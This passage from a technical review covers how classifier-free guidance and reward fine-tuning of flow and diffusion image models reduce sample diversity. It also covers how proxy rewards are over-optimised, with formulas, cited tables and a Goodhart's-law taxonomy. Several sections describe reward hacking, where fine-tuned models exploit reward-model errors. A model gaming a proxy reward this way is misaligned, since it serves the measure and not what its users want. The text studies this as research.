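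The survival of the other outcome is consistent with the team's proof that, however strong the guidance, the reweighting factor W is never narrower than a standard Gaussian in units of the component's own spread. But this bound does not stop a mode's share from shrinking, because magnification moves the modes ever further from the zero-noise sample. In the one-dimensional model, a 55% majority grows only to about 67% at γ = 12, while a 70% majority reaches 96%. We should therefore expect the most diversity to survive for prompts with a near-even split.

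### Recall at different weights

*DiverseFlow* (Morshed and Boddeti, 2025) reports precision and recall for a class-conditional flow model on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. These figures are for the unmodified model, which was the baseline for a method that pushes samples apart.

| γ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

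As the guidance weight γ increases to 2, precision rises and recall, which measures coverage, falls. Between 2 and 4, both fall, which is a sign of over-optimisation. A weight of 4 gives the same precision as a weight of 1.5, but recall is 0.26 instead of 0.44, so the higher weight has no advantage by these two measures.

Ventura and colleagues found a similar trend in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50 prompts and 20 images per prompt at each guidance weight. They computed the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which the image features vary. As the weight rose, this ratio fell for both CLIP and DINOv2 features, and the average features moved further from those of the unguided model. Spreading out all the features by the same factor does not change the participation ratio, so it cannot hide the loss.

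### Whether the loss persists in high dimensions

The examples with exact formulas have one dimension, whereas image models have thousands. In *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss of diversity is a low-dimensional effect. They study two equally likely Gaussian classes whose centres are separated by a distance proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Guidance with exact scores reproduces p(x|c) as d tends to infinity.

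When classes are far apart, p(c|x) is almost exactly 1 throughout class c, so the gradient of the implicit cost vanishes there. Guidance therefore acts only early, before the sample's class is determined, and the rest of the path erases its effect. In simulations with 200 dimensions, the samples had the correct spread even at γ = 21. With five dimensions, the spread fell to 0.85 of the correct value at γ = 2.5 and 0.83 at γ = 21.

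Ventura and colleagues show that if the number of classes grows exponentially with the dimension d, a noisy sample remains compatible with several classes until late in the process, and sometimes until the end. Guidance then keeps acting until too little of the path is left to erase its effect. They derive this with an approximate theory, which agreed better with simulations as d increased. If the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially, they confirm the earlier result. If classes vary continuously, guidance shifts the mean and reduces the variance, whatever the dimension.

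| Analysis | Classes | Loss in high dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Pavasovic and colleagues | Two, well separated | Vanishes |
| Ventura and colleagues | Fewer than exponentially many | Vanishes |
| Ventura and colleagues | Exponentially many | Persists |
| Ventura and colleagues | Continuous | Persists |

Text prompts probably resemble the last two cases, because small changes in wording describe slightly different images. ImageNet has only 1,000 classes, so under the theory samples should lose little diversity there, but recall halved between γ = 1 and γ = 4. At least one of the assumptions must therefore fail in practice.

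One possible explanation is the assumption that each class is a single Gaussian, which leaves no weaker mode to lose. Another is the assumption that the unconditional score is exact. If the real unconditional model is as coarse as Pfrommer and colleagues suppose, its velocity still differs from the conditional one after the class is settled, so guidance keeps changing the sample. Pavasovic and colleagues note that their theory relies on exact scores and cannot explain why guidance improves images in practice. But they found that the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores in real models rises and then falls during sampling, which partly supports their account.

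*Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) shows that, when there are many classes, guidance concentrates samples at the edge of their class only for classes on the outer surface of the data. This effect looks universal in one-dimensional models with two classes because both classes are on the surface.

The results also depend on the type of sampler. Both high-dimensional analyses use a stochastic sampler, whose added noise erases the early push. A deterministic flow adds no noise, so once the conditional velocity takes over, each sample stays the same number of standard deviations from the class centre. Solving the flow equation for the two-class model at γ = 2.5 shows that a sample that would otherwise land at the centre of its class ends about 0.8 standard deviations beyond it, along the line through the two centres. This shift does not shrink as d grows, so high dimension alone does not make a deterministic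 flow exact, although the shift hardly matters for two classes because it affects only one of the d directions.

### Corrected forms of the guidance

The simplest correction varies the weight γ over time. Following their three-stage account, Jin and colleagues increase it until the middle of sampling and then reduce it. At a nominal weight of 9 and with ten network evaluations, this raised the ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.93 and the diversity score from 1.08 to 1.22. With 20 evaluations, the gains were smaller: ImageReward rose from 0.82 to 1.05 and diversity from 1.20 to 1.23. So part of the damage at ten evaluations came from taking large steps with a strong velocity.

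Jiang and Ma derive a related schedule from their formula. In the diffusion models they study, the noise rate varies by about two orders of magnitude, so a constant weight gives the noisiest steps far more influence. Their schedule divides the excess weight, γ − 1, by the noise rate and also reduces this weight near both ends of the path. At high guidance strengths, the schedule reduced saturation and improved the trade-off between diversity and fidelity on three versions of Stable Diffusion.

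Such schedules can limit the contraction but not prevent it. In the Gaussian example, let R(t) be the variance of noisy conditional samples divided by that of noisy unconditional ones. It falls steadily from 1 to 0.5, and the final variance is

0.5·exp(∫ (γ(t) − 1) d ln R)

Because R only falls, any schedule with γ above 1 for part of the path and never below 1 gives a variance under 0.5. Using γ = 3 only between t = 0.3 and t = 0.7 gives 0.20, compared with 0.125 for constant guidance. Ventura and colleagues prove a similar result for stochastic samplers and propose letting γ fall below 1 near the end, which widens the distribution again. In their theory, this can both separate the classes more clearly and increase diversity, but they have not yet tested it on a trained model.

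Another approach changes the state of the sample instead of the weight. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error from a badly chosen weight is proportional to the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional velocities. After each guided step, the method moves the sample to a nearby point where the two velocities almost agree, by repeatedly taking half a step back along the unconditional velocity and half a step forward along the conditional one. The paper reports better fidelity, better prompt alignment and less sensitivity to the weight on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but these gains do not establish that the method preserves more modes.

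*MIST* attributes the failure of flow models at high guidance weights to a drifting mean and an exploding variance. The variance explosion resembles the magnification in Pfrommer and colleagues' model. *MIST*'s correction removes the drift, restores the velocity to its normal size and then damps unstable changes.

Power-law guidance, by Pavasovic and colleagues, makes the strength depend on how much the two scores differ. Write Δ for the conditional score minus the unconditional one. The guided score is

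∇log p_t(x|c) + (γ − 1)·‖Δ‖^α·Δ

Standard guidance has α = 0. With a positive α, guidance weakens where the scores nearly agree and strengthens where they differ most. In the five-dimensional simulation, a positive α raised the spread from 0.85 to 0.91 of the correct value at γ = 2.5, and from 0.83 to 0.92 at γ = 21. The image-model experiments usually used α = 0.9. Each table cell gives the result for standard guidance, then for power-law guidance.

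| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, ImageNet | 2.29, 1.93 | 0.751, 0.780 | 0.582, 0.631 |
| DiT/XL-2, ImageNet | 2.27, 2.05 | 0.829, 0.831 | 0.584, 0.595 |
| Text-to-image diffusion model | 8.58, 8.11 | 0.661, 0.670 | 0.569, 0.553 |
| Text-to-image flow model | 5.20, 4.81 | 0.629, 0.621 | 0.594, 0.619 |

FID improved on all four models and recall on three. The largest gain in recall was 0.049, much less than the 0.26 drop in Morshed and Boddeti's baseline between γ = 1 and γ = 4. The results come from different models, but they suggest that choosing a moderate weight can matter more for diversity than choosing a better formula.

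## Fine-tuning the flow model on a reward

A user who steers a fixed model and finds the samples too alike can lower the guidance weight and generate again. Fine-tuning removes that option, because it trains the network to produce high-reward samples without steering. Every later sample comes from the narrowed distribution, whatever its starting noise. A user who kept the original parameters still has the lost variety, but steering the fine-tuned model can't reliably bring it back, because guidance and selection can't recover a mode that the model practically never produces.

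### Repeated reweighting

One simple way to fine-tune a flow model is to let it generate samples, give the better ones more weight, and train it on them with the usual flow-matching loss. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, worked out where this leads. Let q be the distribution of the training samples and w(x1) a positive weight that grows with the reward. The loss is

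E_q[w(x1)·‖v(x_t, t) − (x1 − x0)‖²]

Averaging over q with the weight w is the same, up to a constant factor, as averaging without weights over the distribution

q_new(x) = w(x)·q(x)/Z

This is therefore the ordinary loss for q_new, and a network that minimises it generates samples from q_new. In the next round, the model draws its training samples from q_new and weights them by w again, which multiplies the density by w a second time. By induction, the distribution after N rounds is

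q_N(x) ∝ w(x)^N·q(x)

The usual choice is w = e^(τr), where r is the reward and τ sets how strongly each round weights it. After N rounds, the result is the tilted target with λ = Nτ, so the weight on the reward grows by τ every round for as long as training continues. In the Gaussian example with τ = 1, the variance is 0.5 after one round and 0.01 after 99.

Fan and colleagues prove that the samples collapse to a single point as N grows, if w has a unique maximum. A short argument shows why. Let A be a region where w is at least b, and B a region where w is at most a, with a < b. Then

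q_N(B)/q_N(A) ≤ (a/b)^N · q(B)/q(A)

The right-hand side falls to zero as long as the original model gives A some probability, so the probability of every region whose reward is clearly below the maximum also falls to zero. If many samples share the maximum reward, they all keep their original relative probabilities.

The theorem also assumes that the network learns each new distribution perfectly. In practice, each round uses a limited number of samples, and a mode missing from them can disappear because the next round has no training examples of it, even if its reward is as high as any other mode's. Fan and colleagues ran a control with τ = 0, in which the model retrained on its own samples without favouring any of them. Its output stayed similar to the original, so retraining alone did not cause the collapse in that experiment.

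### Why equally good digits collapse

The control was part of an MNIST test in which the team fine-tuned a digit model to generate only even numbers. The reward was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd. With τ = 10 and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the reward approached its maximum of 1 and the sample images lost their variety.

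This is surprising, because every clear 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 should score about the same. If they all scored exactly 1, the theorem would predict all five even digits, in every handwriting style the original model could produce.

The likely explanation is that the classifier is slightly more confident about some digits than others. A probability of 0.999 gives a reward of 0.998, and a probability of 0.9999 gives 0.9998. The gap is only 0.0018, but at τ = 10 it raises the second digit's probability relative to the first by 1.8% in every round. If the model learned perfectly, this relative probability would grow about sixfold after 100 rounds and about 8,000-fold after 500. Training amplifies differences in confidence that have nothing to do with whether a digit is even. A reward that gave every digit above some confidence threshold the same score would remove those differences, but not the network's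 own errors, which may also have contributed.

### Policy gradients and Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO reaches much the same result using reinforcement learning. It needs only the value of the reward, so it also works with rewards that have no gradient, such as a count of the objects in an image.

A policy-gradient method has to know how probable each sampling step was, and a deterministic flow offers no such probabilities. Flow-GRPO therefore adds noise at every step and corrects the drift with the score, which turns each step into a draw from a known Gaussian. The model generates a group of images for one prompt, and image i receives the advantage

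A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes the steps that led to images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. Lee and colleagues note that such a rule ties the model to its previous version, not to the original. The model can therefore still move far from the original over many updates.

The connection with the tilted target is clearest in an idealised case, where each update can reshape the whole distribution exactly (a natural-gradient step) and the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation. The density q(x) then changes at the rate q(x)·(r(x) − E[r]), the same rate derived earlier for the tilted target as λ increases. The amount of training therefore acts as the weight λ, as it does in repeated reweighting.

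Dividing by the standard deviation makes the weight λ grow faster as the samples become more alike, because it magnifies the remaining differences in reward. In the Gaussian example, λ reaches 9 after 3.2 units of training, 99 after 5.1 and 999 after 6.7. Without the division, reaching these values would take 9, 99 and 999 units.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in *GARDO*. They trained the model for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions against the prompt, and for 600 steps on an OCR reward, which checks the text in the image. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between image embeddings.

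| Training | GenEval score | Diversity | OCR score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 21.84 | 0.58 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 15.60 | 0.93 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.94 | 15.91 | 0.92 | 19.37 |
| GRPO without the division, with KL penalty | 0.81 | 21.73 | 0.86 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 19.98 | 0.91 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 0.92 | 21.60 |

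Plain GRPO lost 29% of the original diversity on GenEval and 17% on OCR. Removing the normalising division recovered a third of the loss on OCR but only a twentieth on GenEval, so this division is not the main cause of the loss on GenEval.

### Adjoint Matching and the starting noise

If the reward has a gradient, training can use it directly. Adjoint Matching (Domingo-Enrich et al., 2024) treats fine-tuning as a control problem on a noisy version of the flow. It minimises the weighted final cost plus the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models over entire paths. Each update simulates several paths, computes the cost gradient at the end of each, and carries it backwards to obtain a target correction for every step. The network then learns these corrections with a squared-error loss. In *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models*, Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee (2026) acknowledge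 Adjoint Matching's convergence guarantees but criticise the need to simulate several paths for every update.

The path objective has a bias that comes from the starting noise. Fine-tuning changes what happens to each x0 but not how often it occurs. The best the model can do is to reweight the endpoints that are reachable from that x0:

q(x1 | x0) = p(x1 | x0)·e^(−λJ(x1)) / Z(x0)

The average over x0 equals the tilted target only if the normalising constant Z(x0) is the same for every starting point. In the two-value example, when very little noise is added along the path, x0 determines where the path ends, so half the samples still end at each value, as they did with noise optimisation.

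Adjoint Matching removes the bias by adding so much noise early on that the endpoint no longer depends on x0. For the straight-line path, this "memoryless" schedule has variance

σ_t² = 2(1 − t)/t

per unit of time, which is unbounded at the start and zero at the end. After training, the velocity field can run as an ordinary deterministic flow.

The next table gives the optimum of the path objective in the Gaussian example for λ = 9. The last column gives the variance of a tilted target with the same expected cost.

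| Noise during training | Mean | Variance | Expected cost | Variance of tilted target at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (limit) | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Constant, σ = 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Constant, σ = 1 | 1.75 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.111 |
| Memoryless | 1.80 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.100 |

With too little noise, the model moves less than the weight λ implies, and its samples are less diverse than they could be. At σ = 0.3, they have only about 60% of the variance possible at the same cost. A user who raised λ to make up for the weak effect would lose more diversity than necessary. The memoryless schedule corrects this bias, but a large λ still narrows the target distribution.

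### What a KL penalty changes

The standard defence against collapse is to penalise the reward by β times the KL divergence from the original model. At the optimum, this fixes the weight on the reward at λ = 1/β, so the collapse is only partial. But at the KL weight of 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, even a small reward gap still eliminates a mode in practice.

The idealised policy gradient also shows what happens on the way to the optimum. When the model has reached the tilted target with weight λ, the penalty cancels a fraction βλ of the reward signal, so the weight grows at the rate 1 − βλ. After training for a time s, it is

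λ(s) = (1 − e^(−βs))/β

With β = 0.01, reaching λ = 50 takes 69 units of training instead of 50, and reaching λ = 90 takes 230 instead of 90. Runs with and without the penalty pass through the same series of tilted targets, so at equal reward they would produce equally varied samples. The penalty only slows the run and determines which target it ends at.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports this pattern in practice. The KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking once they reached comparable rewards. For example, when GenEval was the only reward, images often had simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. The comparison is based on how the images looked, and the paper gives no diversity figures for it.

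The table from He and colleagues is not clear evidence against this. Their run with β = 0.01 kept nearly all the original diversity, but its GenEval score was 0.81, compared with 0.94 without the penalty. We can't tell whether the penalty protected diversity or only limited how far the model was optimised. To find out, one would need the diversity of the unpenalised run when its score passed 0.81.

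Real training can also depart from the idealised path. Updates based on small groups of images contain random errors, which can shift probability between kinds of image that score equally well. A penalty that pulls the model back towards the original proportions would reduce these shifts, so it could preserve diversity even at equal reward.

### Moving the reference

He and colleagues object to the KL penalty for a different reason. The original model is usually worse than the one being trained, so a penalty for departing from it increasingly holds back learning as the two diverge. They tested this by training on prompts for one to nine objects and then asking for ten or eleven.

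| Training | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The penalty clearly slowed learning on the trained task. On the new counts, the weaker penalty made almost no difference, but the stronger one cut accuracy for ten objects by about two thirds.

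GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks unreliable, about 10% of them, because they rank much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models. It also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates.

Replacing the reference removes the finite limit on λ. If training converged after every replacement, each stage would add 1/β to the weight, so K stages would give K/β, the same accumulation as in repeated reweighting. The penalty also doesn't restrain the other 90% of the images. Even so, this version of GARDO kept more diversity than plain GRPO (19.98 compared with 15.60) at the same GenEval score of 0.95. The two extra reward models may explain the difference, since they identify images that the KL divergence alone can't.

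GARDO's diversity-shaped advantage acts on variety directly. For each image in a group of 24, He and colleagues compute the cosine distance d_i to its nearest neighbour, using DINOv3 features. They then replace the advantage by

A_i·d_i if A_i > 0, and A_i otherwise

A good image with a near-copy in the group therefore keeps almost none of its advantage, while one unlike the rest keeps more. Bad images gain nothing from being unusual. Adding this term raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95 on GenEval and from 19.89 to 21.60 on OCR, with no loss of score. Among training methods that reached a GenEval score of 0.95, diversity ranged from 15.60 to 24.95. This is good evidence that plain GRPO lost far more diversity than was necessary to reach that score.

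The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because average cosine distance is close to what the method trains for. Image artefacts could also raise this distance, but they are probably not the main reason for the gain, since GARDO's images scored 9.27 on HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, compared with 6.73 for plain GRPO and 9.70 for the original model.

Researchers also disagree about what the target should be. He and colleagues count it as a failure when two images have equal rewards but the fine-tuned model rarely produces one of them because the original model rarely did. The tilted target requires this behaviour. In their small demonstration with Gaussian clusters, GARDO found every high-reward cluster, including one to which the original model gave a tenth of the density of the others. That is useful to someone looking for new solutions, but it is a distortion for anyone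 who wants the original proportions, for example because they represent a Bayesian prior.

### The Wasserstein penalty

Fan and colleagues penalise the change in velocity instead. They add α·‖v − v_ref‖² to the reward-weighted loss, where v_ref is the original velocity. The justification is a bound on the Wasserstein distance W between the final distributions of the two models:

W² ≤ e^(2L)·∫₀¹ E‖v − v_ref‖² dt

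L measures how sharply one of the velocity fields changes from point to point. The team prefers this to a KL penalty because exact likelihoods take a lot of computation for a deterministic flow.

For a noisy sampler, the two penalties are closely related. A formula that Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee use for the KL divergence between noisy processes also depends only on the squared difference of their drifts. For the straight-line path with memoryless noise, it reduces to

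KL = ∫₀¹ (t/(1 − t))·E‖v − v_ref‖² dt

The KL penalty thus weights late steps more heavily, while the Wasserstein penalty weights all steps equally. Any difference in their effect on diversity must come from this weighting, the strength of the penalty, or the rest of the training method.

The effect of the Wasserstein penalty follows from minimising the loss at each point. Write v_w for the velocity that leads to the reweighted distribution, and w̄ for the average weight of the endpoints reachable from that point. The best velocity is

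v = (w̄·v_w + α·v_ref)/(w̄ + α)

In the Gaussian example, if v_ref makes up 10% of this average everywhere and τ = 1, the variance settles at 0.20 and the mean at 1.48 over successive rounds. Without the penalty, the variance would shrink to zero. With it, the variance stays close to the 0.24 of a tilted target with the same expected cost.

Fan and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They derive q_N ∝ q·exp(Nτr − β·ΣD), where D measures the change in velocity for samples near x and β is proportional to α. The derivation treats each sample's training loss as a negative reward, but minimising a regression loss does not reweight samples in this way. If D settled to a constant at each point, the formula would even predict collapse onto the sample with the best penalised reward.

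The formula for v also shows that the effect of α depends on the size of the weights. In the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments, the reward was the raw CLIP score, with τ = 0.1 and α = 1. The original model scored 28.69, which gives a weight of about 18, so v_ref made up only about 5% of the average unless the code rescales the weights. Adding a constant to every reward would change that share without changing the ranking of the images.

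In the MNIST test, raising α from 0 to 0.8 made the digits more varied with little loss of reward. A test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, rewarded images that compress to small files. There, a larger α lowered both the reward and the estimated distance from the original model. Training penalises this distance directly, so the decrease does not show how many kinds of image the model could still produce. Some loss of variety was also intended in this test, since plain images compress best.

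Fan and colleagues give diversity figures only for their Stable Diffusion 3 test, an ablation on an unusual prompt, "a cat in the sky". They added the penalty to their own method and to RAFT and ReFT, two other methods that train on the model's own samples. They measured diversity as the average distance between CLIP embeddings, which was 4.78 for the original model.

| Method | CLIP score, no penalty | CLIP score, with penalty | Diversity, no penalty | Diversity, with penalty |
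|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The penalty increased both reward and diversity in all three cases. A penalty that only slowed training would have lowered the reward, as it did on CIFAR-10. The runs without it apparently lost diversity without gaining reward, probably through errors that built up as the model trained on its own output. These results are the best evidence here that a penalty can do more than delay collapse. But each score averages only 64 samples, and both the reward and the diversity measure use CLIP.

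Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee use a similar penalty to fine-tune on a new dataset instead of a reward. They prove that the best velocity is (v_new + β·v_ref)/(1 + β), where v_new is the velocity for the new data, and they lower β gradually to zero during training. By the end, the training target is the new data alone, so the penalty can prevent a loss of diversity during training but can't add variety that the new data lack. In their own tests, the method trained more stably than the methods they compared it with and gave equal or greater diversity.

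### Which steps to train

Another approach trains the model on only some of the sampling steps. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) start with a few early steps and add more as training proceeds. They argue that an early change moves the finished sample further than a late one, and that changing fewer steps compresses the distribution less. Their method also branches promising partial samples and drops the others.

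They compared iADD with two other reinforcement learning methods, DDPO and B²-DiffuRL, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model. At any given level of diversity, iADD had the highest CLIP score. Comparing the methods at equal diversity avoids the problem with the KL results, because a method can't look better just by stopping at a lower reward. As the reward rose, images from DDPO and B²-DiffuRL became cartoonish and oversaturated, while those from iADD stayed photorealistic.

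*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. They argue that the final reward depends too weakly on any single early step to train that step reliably. Their method uses the reward only in the middle of sampling, together with a term that encourages exploration, and aims for stable convergence at the end. At matched aesthetic scores, it produced more varied images than the methods it was compared with.

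The two recommendations carry different risks. As the analysis of classifier-free guidance showed, early steps largely determine which mode a sample ends up in, and late steps determine the detail within it. Training the early steps can therefore shift probability between modes. The tilted target may require such a shift, but the shift can also eliminate a rare mode. Leaving the early steps untrained preserves the proportions between modes, even where the reward justifies changing them.

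Both teams tested their own method against rivals, as did Fan and He and their colleagues. Such comparisons can favour the new method if its designers tune it more carefully than the alternatives. The results on early and middle steps come from diffusion models, so the best choice for a flow model is still unknown.

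## Costs that are proxies for what is wanted

The guidance cost is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the user cannot score directly. The cost can then keep falling while the samples stop improving or get worse. This is a different problem from the loss of diversity discussed in earlier sections, and a remedy for one does not necessarily help with the other.

### Two separate failures

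Samples can lose diversity even when the cost is correct. In the three-parameter physical model of Wang and colleagues, the cost measured exactly what the team wanted, but noise optimisation still narrowed the spread of the parameter that the cost did not depend on.

Proxy failure can also occur without loss of diversity. Let the base distribution be N(0, 1) and suppose the user wants x close to 2, so the true cost is (x − 2)²/2. The guidance cost is J(x) = −x, which is lower for larger x. This is a reasonable proxy at first, since 98% of base samples lie below 2. The tilted target is N(λ, 1).

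| λ | Mean | Variance | Expected guidance cost | Expected true cost | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −4 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | −6 | 8.5 | 18 |

Guidance helps up to λ = 2. At λ = 4 the true cost is back to its starting value, and at λ = 6 it is more than three times that value, although the samples are just as varied. A better sampler would not help, because these figures already assume exact sampling.

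Image models often show both failures together. When Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.98, but the images lost their backgrounds, which GenEval does not score, and repeated the same structures. Training on human-preference rewards instead led to recurring styles, colours and visual templates. Combining GenEval with a preference reward restored richer scenes, but shortcuts could still dominate if training went on long enough, so the team recommends early stopping.

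### Why the lowest-cost samples carry the largest errors

The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. The tilted target multiplies the base density by e^(λ·true reward) and by e^(λ·error), so it amplifies errors as strongly as real quality. Once nearly every sample has the wanted property, the errors account for almost all the remaining differences in score.

Suppose 10% of base samples have the wanted property. These samples have a true reward of 1, and the others have a true reward of 0. The reward model adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

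| λ | Samples with the property | Average error | Average proxy reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.2 | 1.14 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.4 | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 2.0 | 3.00 | 52.3 |

Raising λ from 5 to 50 increases the proxy reward by 1.86 but the true reward by only 0.06. Nearly all the extra KL divergence comes from selecting samples with unusually favourable errors.

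In this example the error is random and doesn't depend on what the sample looks like. A real reward model makes similar errors on similar images, so the most overrated images tend to lie in a few regions. Selecting for errors therefore also crowds samples into those regions. This probably explains why the even digits collapsed in the fine-tuning experiment.

### The Darcy flow experiment

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the real aim for Darcy flow, which describes how a fluid moves through a porous material. The material's permeability determines the fluid's pressure, which a numerical solver can compute. They trained a flow model on 10,000 solved examples to generate both fields together on a 64×64 grid, and added a training penalty for violating the physical equation.

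The task was to generate permeability fields that fit a partly observed pressure field. Many different permeability fields can fit the same observations. To test one properly, the team had to solve the equation for its true pressure and compare that with the observations. They call the size of the mismatch validity, so lower is better. The sampler had no access to the true pressure, so the guidance cost used the pressure that the model generated alongside the permeability. This proxy is reliable only while the generated pressure agrees with the true one.

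The team multiplied the cost by 1,000 and tuned every method before looking at validity. They also compared noise optimisation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples of the starting noise by simulating a moving particle and then accepting or rejecting its new position. The table gives the median over 25 samples, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Method | Guidance cost | Validity error | Gap between generated and true pressure |
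|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.051 (0.905–1.289) | 1.006 (0.860–1.269) | 0.214 (0.170–0.274) |
| Gradient guidance, g^cov-A | 0.033 (0.030–0.054) | 0.993 (0.857–1.304) | 0.289 (0.247–0.351) |
| Noise optimisation, Gaussian penalty | 0.212 (0.164–0.297) | 0.907 (0.503–1.875) | 0.430 (0.177–0.771) |
| D-Flow, norm penalty | 0.177 (0.121–0.203) | 0.474 (0.416–0.562) | 0.191 (0.157–0.213) |
| Hamiltonian sampling | 0.277 (0.239–0.335) | 0.591 (0.532–0.654) | 0.189 (0.169–0.229) |

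Compared with no guidance, gradient guidance reduced the guidance cost by 97% but the validity error by only 1%. Ranking the methods by guidance cost would have put it first.

This is probably because the cost depends only on the pressure, so its gradient with respect to the permeability is zero at the predicted endpoint. The endpoint covariance would carry a change in pressure over to the permeability, but g^cov-A omits it. The guidance therefore changes the pressure directly, while the permeability changes only if the network responds to the altered pressure in later steps.

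D-Flow and Hamiltonian sampling change the starting noise but not the velocity field, so the two generated fields change together. Their generated pressures matched the true ones slightly better than the unguided model's did. Noise optimisation with the Gaussian penalty was much less reliable. A quarter of its samples had validity errors of 0.503 or less, but another quarter had errors of 1.875 or more. The penalty pulls the noise towards zero, which may explain why this method's generated pressures were far from the true ones.

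D-Flow, an optimiser, had the best result on validity, halving the error of the unguided model. Hamiltonian sampling reduced the error by 41%. A correct sampler should leave a somewhat higher cost than an optimiser.

Validity applies to one sample at a time, so 25 copies of one good field would score as well as 25 different good ones. D-Flow produced the most valid solutions in this test, but 25 samples are too few to show whether it also covered the range of valid solutions.

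### Goodhart's law and its variants

This kind of failure is called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", and *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this remark to the design of AI systems. The better-known version is that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces that version to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

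The law does not explain why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

| Type | Mechanism | Example in guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | A classifier's uneven confidence in equally clear digits |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds | The linear cost above x = 2 |
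| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without changing the goal | Gradient guidance on the generated pressure |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | None when the cost and the sampler are fixed |

Regressional error affects every imperfect proxy. If the true reward and the error are independent Gaussians with variances a and b, true improvement makes up a share a/(a + b) of any gain in the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, that share is 80%. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest type to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction removes the forecast's bias but does not necessarily improve the selection. If every sample's score is equally noisy, shrinking all the scores by 20% leaves their ranking unchanged.

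Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the proxy may work well on every sample seen before optimisation and fail only on the unusual samples that optimisation produces, just as a model that interpolates well can extrapolate badly.

The Darcy result with gradient guidance fits the causal type best. In the training data, the permeability determines the pressure, so a matching pressure is good evidence of a suitable permeability. Changing the pressure directly breaks this link. Manheim and Garrabrant's comparable example is a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning.

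In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, an adversarial failure requires an agent with its own goals. A sampler that follows a fixed gradient has no goals, so its failures belong to the other types, even when gradient guidance acts like an adversarial perturbation and produces an image that a reward model scores too highly.

### Best-of-N and the over-optimisation curves

The most systematic measurements of proxy failure come from language models. Many of them use best-of-N selection, which here keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward. Its distance from the base model has a simple formula. Give each sample a rank u, the fraction of base samples that score below it. For base samples, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1), so its KL divergence from the base is

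E[ln(N·u^(N−1))] = ln N + (N − 1)·E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses E[ln u] = −1/N. The result is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be smaller when individual outputs have substantial probability. For example, if the base model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats for any N.

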